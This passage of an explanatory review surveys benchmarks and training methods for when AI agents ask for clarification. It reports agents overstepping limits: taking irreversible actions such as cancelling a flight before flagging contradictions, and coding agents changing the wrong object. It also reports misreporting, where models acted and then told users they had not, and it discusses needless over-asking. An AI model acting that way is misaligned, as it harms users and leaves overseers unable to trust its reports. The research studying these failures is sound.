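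A stricter test uses pairs of requests that differ in one detail, so that the assistant should ask about one and act on the other, and gives credit only if it handles both correctly. An assistant that ignores the request and asks at random with probability p passes p(1 − p) of the pairs, which is at most 25 percent. B would pass between 50 and 60 percent, and A at most 10 percent.

*CLEAT* (2026) presents an agent trained to ask for clarification. On instructions from the IN3 collection, the agent asked for clarification on 85.6 percent of the vague ones and made the right decision on 84 percent of all instructions. Other methods that asked about equally often differed substantially in overall accuracy, so how often an agent asks is a poor guide to its judgment.

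Balanced accuracy weights both mistakes equally, but they are rarely equally bad. Suppose a question takes the user 1 minute, and skipping a needed question wastes M minutes on average. Over the 100 requests, A's user then loses 90 + 5M minutes and B's user loses 35 + 20M. A is the better assistant when M is above about 3.7, so even its indiscriminate questions are worth asking before permanent deletions.

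That result depends on half the requests being unclear. If only 50 in 1,000 were, A would ask 900 questions and B 125, and A would do better than B only if M was above about 52 minutes. With that many questions, A's user would probably also stop reading them. Testers should therefore publish the first two rows of the table separately, so that developers can apply their own time estimates and mix of requests.

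### How often agents stop when they should

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied paired scoring to agents that use tools. It has 263 pairs of generated tasks in simulated settings such as travel booking and file management. One task in each pair is clear, and the other is the same except for a single change that gives the agent a reason to stop, such as a missing detail, contradictory instructions or a tool that fails. To pass the second task, the agent has to refuse or ask a question without having already taken the action in doubt. A program checks what the agent did, and a language model judges what it told the user.

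The table gives the percentage of tasks or pairs passed. The last two columns cover the pairs closest to an elliptical request.

| Model | Clear task | Task with a reason to stop | Both | Both, missing detail | Both, ambiguous action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5 | 65.4 | 59.5 | 69.4 | 33.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5 | 79.0 | 59.4 | 55.3 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7 | 43.6 | 39.7 | 34.2 | 28.1 |
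| Average of 17 models | 80.6 | 59.1 | 45.7 | 51 | 39 |

The top two models are practically tied but make opposite mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro more often goes ahead when it should stop, and Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at stopping than at acting. On average, the models did worse when the action was ambiguous than when a detail was missing. This suggests that a request like "do something about that log file" is harder for them than "delete the old log files", though each category has only 30 to 39 pairs. Both leading models now have successors, which may score higher.

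Being better at completing tasks didn't make a model better at stopping. A model that completed the clear task in a pair was, if anything, slightly less likely to stop on the other one. Between generations, Claude models improved at stopping by 13 points and Gemini models by 22, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at the clear tasks but worse at stopping.

These scores overstate how well the models ask, because a refusal counts as much as a question. An agent passes if it replies "I can't do this" to an unclear request, although a user who only forgot to name a folder would much rather be asked which folder they meant.

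*ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on conversations in which the user may answer the assistant's question badly. It contains 6,120 dialogues with six kinds of simulated user. One gives precise answers, one is vague, one changes the subject, one contradicts itself, one gets facts wrong, and one refuses to clarify and may tell the assistant to get on with it. At each turn, the model has to either ask again or answer. All ten models tested tended to answer too early, and they did worse as the conversations went on.

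By design, four of the six kinds of reply generally call for another question. The benchmark is therefore better at detecting missed questions than needless ones, and a model that always asked would probably score well on overall accuracy. The user who refuses to clarify is a useful exception, because the model should then answer. That rule is harder to apply to an agent with a delete command. If a user responds to "Delete the backups or move them?" with "just sort it out", the assistant should probably move them, since the user has declined to choose and only moving them is reversible.

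### Whether higher stakes make agents more careful

The models in Liu and colleagues' benchmark were no more likely to stop before changing something than before writing a report. Among tasks that contained a reason to stop, they passed 58.5 percent of those that involved changing something and 61.8 percent of those that only required information. In one case, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the user's instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. In 115 runs, about 2.6 percent, a model took the action and then told the user that it hadn't.

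Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, found much the same with coding agents. They chose 69 kinds of routine operation, such as deleting stale branches or rolling back a release, and wrote 32 instructions for each. The instructions vary in three ways:

- how clearly they state the action (four levels)
- how precisely they identify the object, from a full name to something like "the old one" (four levels)
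- whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to a shared system (two levels)

The simulated system and the correct action stay the same across all 32 versions, so any difference in behavior comes from the wording. A program compares the system before and after each run to check whether the agent changed the wrong object or did more than necessary.

The agents ran in five combinations of product (Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode) and model. According to the paper's abstract, they crossed at least one of these boundaries in 56 to 68 percent of runs. The introduction gives the same figures as a share of only the runs in which the agent acted, which would make the overall rate lower. Neither version shows how often agents cross these boundaries under everyday instructions, because only two of the 32 wordings are fully explicit about both the action and the object.

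Agents changed the wrong thing mainly because references to the object were vague. Signs that a mistake would affect a shared system barely made them less likely to act. The people in Tsvilodub and colleagues' experiment also adjusted little for the stakes, but someone about to wipe a real company database would presumably be more careful. Since models don't reliably adjust for the stakes themselves, developers have good reason to set a separate threshold for each tool, as OpenAI's prompting guide recommends.

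### Asking, assuming and not noticing

A model that doesn't ask may have noticed a gap in the request and filled it deliberately, or it may have missed the gap. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) separated these cases for deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. They took complete research questions and removed the scope, the technical terms, the user's preferences, or all three. The agents' instructions didn't mention that a question might be incomplete. A language model then sorted the responses into three groups, and its labels closely matched human judgments on a sample of 192.

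The table shows, in percentages, what the agents did with ResearchQA, the largest of the three question sets, after the researchers had removed everything they could.

| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Didn't notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1 | 7.6 | 74.3 |
| DR Tulu | 0.2 | 12.6 | 87.2 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2 | 6.0 | 92.8 |

On another set, DeepResearch Bench, the agents stated assumptions more often, in 18 to 51 percent of their responses, but they still rarely asked.

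The reports got much worse at meeting the original need, with scores falling by 26 to 65 percent depending on the agent and the question set. In one example, the full question was about treating bleeding after a tonsillectomy with inhaled tranexamic acid. When the question didn't mention the operation, DR Tulu wrote mainly about patients coughing up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. The cited sources supported the claims about as well as before, so checking the citations would not have revealed the problem.

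In three of the four conditions, reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than reports in which the agent noticed no gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents noticed only the more serious gaps, which would bias the comparison against stating assumptions. The scoring also gave the user no chance to object, though correcting an assumption after a long report is finished would require a second report.

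Some questions didn't need clarifying even after the researchers removed a detail. When they cut "moderate-to-severe" from a question about treating eczema with methotrexate, the report still covered everything and kept its perfect score, so some of the responses in the last column of the table were reasonable. The classification also covers only incomplete questions, so we can't tell how often the agents would have asked about complete ones.

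*AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that when the goal was incomplete or ambiguous, agents' success rate would rise by about 15 percentage points if they received the information they asked for. Clarification would do little, however, to stop agents from breaking the task's constraints. The rate of asking varied more between harnesses (standard deviation 7.4 points) than between models (3.9 points). A *harness* is the software around a model that gives it tools and carries out its actions. A developer who has measured how often a model asks in one product should therefore measure it again in another.

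### What people leave out and what they approve

Figures from real use are scarcer. To make their incomplete questions realistic, Wen and colleagues collected two weeks of conversations between DR Tulu and three junior researchers. The researchers rephrased a question whenever the answer was unsatisfactory, which produced 203 pairs of first and final versions. In 176 pairs, the final version added information missing from the first. Of these final versions, 45 percent added scope, 37 percent added a technical term and 33 percent added a preference, with some adding more than one.

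Scope was thus the most common omission, and the one people are least likely to notice in their own requests, because they know which period or place they mean. But the researchers shared only questions that had gone wrong the first time, so these figures don't show how often people leave something out. Three researchers are also far too few to represent users in general.

Ji and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that Claude Code users approve 93 percent of permission prompts, which the company gives as a reason for a mode with fewer prompts. The figure doesn't show whether users read the prompts. Suppose users approve every action they want. If they want 90 percent of the proposed actions, they also approve 30 percent of the unwanted ones. If they want only 70 percent, they approve 77 percent of the unwanted ones.

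To tell these apart, a developer would need to know how often users later undo an action they approved. The prompts are also rather different from questions about an unclear request, because the product shows them according to a fixed setting, whether or not the request is unclear.

### Why preference training discourages questions

Developers commonly train language models on people's preferences. A rater sees a message with two possible replies and picks the better one, and training makes replies like the chosen one more likely. This method makes it hard to judge the value of a question, because raters usually judge only the next reply, and a question helps only after the user answers it.

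Suppose a user asks for a company's tax-loss figure, and the assistant has a table with one figure for 2018 and one for 2019. The assistant can give the 2019 figure or ask which year the user means. A correct figure scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so if half of users want each year, giving the 2019 figure scores 0.5 on average. A rater who judges only the assistant's first reply might give the question 0.2, because it contains no figure. But once the user answers, the assistant can give the right figure, and the whole exchange might score 0.9 after a deduction for the delay. Asking therefore scores higher than guessing only if the rater judges the whole conversation.

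To address this problem, Michael Zhang, Bradley Knox and Eunsol Choi proposed simulating how the conversation would continue after each reply and labeling the preference according to the outcome. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, object that such a label shows only which reply was preferred. A question that resolves the ambiguity and one that barely helps can get the same label, so the model learns to ask questions but may not learn which ones are useful.

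Raters penalizing clarifying questions probably doesn't fully explain why assistants rarely ask them. Li and colleagues first trained a model to imitate about 1,300 conversations that contained such questions, with no rater penalizing them at that stage. The model's answers improved, but it never asked a question in the test. Copying examples of good questions evidently isn't enough to teach a model when to ask one.

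### Rewarding a question for what the reply reveals

Li and colleagues' own method, CIGAsk, appeared in September 2026. It gives a separate reward for each useful question. Training goes as follows:

1. The model receives a question with a table or a passage of text, and may think, ask the user something, or answer.
2. If it asks, another language model, GPT-4o, replies as the user. GPT-4o knows what the user really wants.
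3. A frozen copy of the model calculates how likely the correct answer is with the user's reply and without it. The difference between the two log probabilities is the *information gain*, and the model receives a reward in proportion to it.
4. When the model gives its final answer, it receives a reward for accuracy.
5. It also receives a bonus of 0.3 if it asked about an ambiguous question. It loses 0.3 if it answered an ambiguous question without asking, or if it asked about a clear one. Answering a clear question without asking earns no bonus.
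6. The model tries each question five times, and training strengthens the attempts that earned more than the others.

In symbols, if y is the correct answer, h the conversation so far and u the user's reply, the information gain is

IG = log P(y | h, u) − log P(y | h)

In the tax-loss example, the prompted model that Li and colleagues used for comparison asked, "Could you provide more context?" The simulated user only repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong total. The CIGAsk model asked, "Which period are you asking about?", learned that it was 2019 and answered correctly. If learning the year raises the probability of the right figure from 0.5 to 0.95, the information gain is log 1.9, or about 0.64. Repeating the request doesn't change the probability, so the information gain from the vague question is zero.

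Li and colleagues tested the method on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables, 16 percent of which are ambiguous. The results table includes versions of the method without some of the rewards. Answer quality is the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1, and balanced accuracy is calculated from the two rates of asking.

| Method | Answer quality | Asked, ambiguous | Asked, clear | Balanced accuracy |
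|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to answer directly | 0.31 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Prompt to ask first every time | 0.18 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Prompt that leaves the choice to the model | 0.48 | 33% | 41% | 46% |
| Imitation of example conversations | 0.58 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| CIGAsk | 0.80 | 87% | 26% | 81% |
| CIGAsk without information gain | 0.74 | 76% | 17% | 80% |
| CIGAsk without the bonus | 0.74 | 17% | 4% | 57% |

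When the prompt let the model either ask or answer, it asked more often about clear questions than about ambiguous ones, so its judgment was slightly worse than chance. The last two rows show the effect of removing each reward. Without information gain, the model decided when to ask about as well, but its answers got worse. Without the bonus, it rarely asked, and its questions failed about twice as often. In some failures, the model answered its own question instead of waiting for the user. An agent that did this after asking "Shall I delete the backups?" could delete them without the user's permission.

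Out of 1,000 questions like those in PACIFIC, about 160 would be ambiguous, and the model would ask for clarification on about 140 of them. It would also ask for clarification on about 218 of the 840 clear ones, so roughly three in five of its requests would be needless. On two sets of general-knowledge questions that weren't in its training data, it asked for clarification only 6 and 9 percent of the time.

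The size of the bonus also determines how much doubt justifies a clarifying question. If the chance that the user's question is ambiguous is p, asking earns 0.6p − 0.3 on average and not asking earns −0.3p, so the bonus favors asking whenever p is above one third. Training rescales the rewards, which may shift this threshold somewhat. Like Matsnev's fixed threshold, though, it does not depend on how much harm a mistake would do. For an agent that can delete files, a developer would need to make the penalty for not asking depend on the action.

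### A second model that does the asking

In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (June 2026), Deng, Li and colleagues applied a similar idea to agents that act. They used τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline and can use tools to look up and change things. They left the agent unchanged and trained a small second model, the *clarifier*, to ask questions on its behalf.

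The agent starts with a vague version of the customer's goal. After each tool call, the clarifier receives the result and decides whether to ask the customer a question. In training, its reward is how much the customer's reply raises the average log probability of the words in the customer's true goal. Asking nothing earns zero. An answer that only adds clutter can lower this probability and earn a negative reward, so the clarifier learns to ask only when the answer is likely to be informative.

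Deng and colleagues had the simulated customer give details only when a question was specific and relevant. If the customer had revealed the goal in response to any question, the clarifier could have earned the reward by asking "Can you tell me more?" every time.

They trained the clarifier on shop tasks and tested it on 115 new shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. The table gives the average success rate for the two kinds of task with one fairly weak agent.

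| Clarifier | Success | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4% | 0 |
| Untrained | 14.9% | 4.2 |
| Trained on ratings of its questions by a language model | 13.2% | 2.9 |
| Trained on information gain | 17.8% | 1.3 |
| None, but the agent gets the full goal at the start | 18.0% | 0 |

The untrained clarifier asked more than three times as many questions as the one trained on information gain, but its questions didn't help. Training on ratings did worse still, lowering success on airline tasks from 14.3 to 8 percent. This gives some support to the complaint about raters, since a question can look good to a judge without helping the agent. But the judge here was a language model that rated only the questions, so the comparison doesn't test whether human raters prefer answers over questions.

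Across five agents, the success rate rose from 23.6 percent without a clarifier to 27.3 percent with the trained one. The gain was 1.4 points on shop tasks and 5.4 points on airline tasks. The exact size of the airline gain is uncertain because each airline task is worth 2 points.

The last row of the table shows that the first agent failed at 82 percent of the tasks even with the full goal from the start, so no clarifier could have prevented most of its failures, which had causes other than missing information. The trained clarifier recovered nearly all of the small loss caused by vagueness. When Deng and colleagues varied the maximum number of questions, success peaked at a moderate limit and then leveled off or fell, apparently because the extra exchanges distracted the agent.

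The method needs more work on when the clarifier asks and which model calculates the reward. The clarifier asks questions only after the agent has used a tool. This is fine when a search has failed, but it is too late if the tool has deleted something, so an assistant that can do lasting harm would need the same check before it acts. Deng and colleagues let the clarifier score its own questions as it learned. When Li and colleagues tried this instead of scoring with a frozen copy, answer quality fell from 0.80 to 0.61, and the model asked about only 23 percent of ambiguous questions. The difference may come from the tasks or the strict customer, but a developer starting a new project would be safer with the frozen copy.

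### What Grice's maxims add to a prompt

Training isn't the only option. Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Gricean Norms as a Basis for Effective Collaboration*, put Grice's maxims into the instructions for GPT-4. The model helped a person reach a gem in a grid of locked doors and colored keys, by following 55 instructions. The prompt turned each maxim into a check on the instruction:

| Maxim | What the model looks for | Example | What it should do |
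|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | A missing detail | "Can you pass me the red keys?", without saying how many | Infer the detail and act |
| Quality | Something false | A request for a green key when there is none | Ask, offering alternatives |
| Relation | No connection with the task | "Can you dance?" | Ask, offering alternatives |
| Manner | Several possible meanings | "Unlock a red door", when there are two alike | Ask, offering alternatives |

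With these norms, the model got 95 percent of the actions right, compared with 75 percent without them, and its replies were a little over half as long. The prompt without norms also covered common ground, relevance theory and how to infer what a person has in mind, and it included the same number of worked examples. The norms made the model name the problem with an instruction before it responded. In the example with the red keys, the grid had three red keys and two red doors. The model with norms identified that the instruction gave no number, inferred that the person needed two keys, and fetched them, while the model without norms fetched one.

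That extra step may matter more than Grice's maxims. A plain checklist for missing, false, irrelevant or ambiguous information might have worked equally well, but Saad and colleagues didn't test one. The first author also rated the responses, which is a weakness because some measures, such as clarity, are subjective. The model recognized every unclear instruction but wrongly labeled three of the 20 clear ones incomplete.

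If the grid already shows that two keys are needed, the speaker has arguably given enough information, so treating the missing detail as a violation doesn't quite match Grice's idea. The practical rule is still sound. The assistant fills in a missing detail when the situation makes it clear, and asks when several possibilities remain. The rule would need an exception for harmful actions, which don't occur in the game, where fetching the wrong key wastes only a few moves.

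### Patient users and missing hints

Most of these results rely on simulated users, which are more patient than real ones. GPT-4o had been given the true intention, so it answered every question from the CIGAsk model accurately. The strict customer was harder to get information from, but it never got angry or ended the chat. The difficult users in ClarifyMT-Bench did not become more difficult as the questions continued. Li and colleagues and Deng and colleagues acknowledge that real replies would be less reliable.

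A tester could correct part of this by making the simulated user tire of questions. After each needless question, the user could become a little more likely to approve the next proposal without reading it. An assistant that asked too much would score worse later in the same test, when the user approved a deletion they didn't want. The tester would have to try several settings for how quickly the user tires.

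The other large gap is in testing hints. These benchmarks mostly remove something from a complete request, so the result is elliptical but still plainly a request. A user who asks an agent to delete "the old one" clearly wants something deleted. Ji and colleagues come closest to testing hints, because their vaguest instructions leave the agent to judge whether the user wants it to act now. Saad and colleagues use several instructions that begin with "can you", but the model always treats them as instructions. "Can you dance?" counts as an irrelevant request, though the user might just be curious.

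None of these studies tests indirect directives specifically. The tests that do, such as the Korean one with its pairs of identical remarks, score only the interpretation and give no credit for asking. Li and colleagues note that their bonus depends on what annotators considered ambiguous, so a model may work less well for people who phrase things differently from the annotators, such as users who hint out of politeness.

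A better test would combine the two designs by keeping the user's words the same and changing the situation so that the right response changes too. The full-disk message could appear in three situations. In the first, the assistant has records of the user moving the old backups to the same drive every month, and it should move them again. In the second, it has no such records and should check the sizes and then ask. In the third, the user has just said that a colleague is clearing the disk this afternoon, and the assistant should leave the backups alone. An assistant that always asks, always acts or always takes remarks literally would respond correctly in only one of the three.
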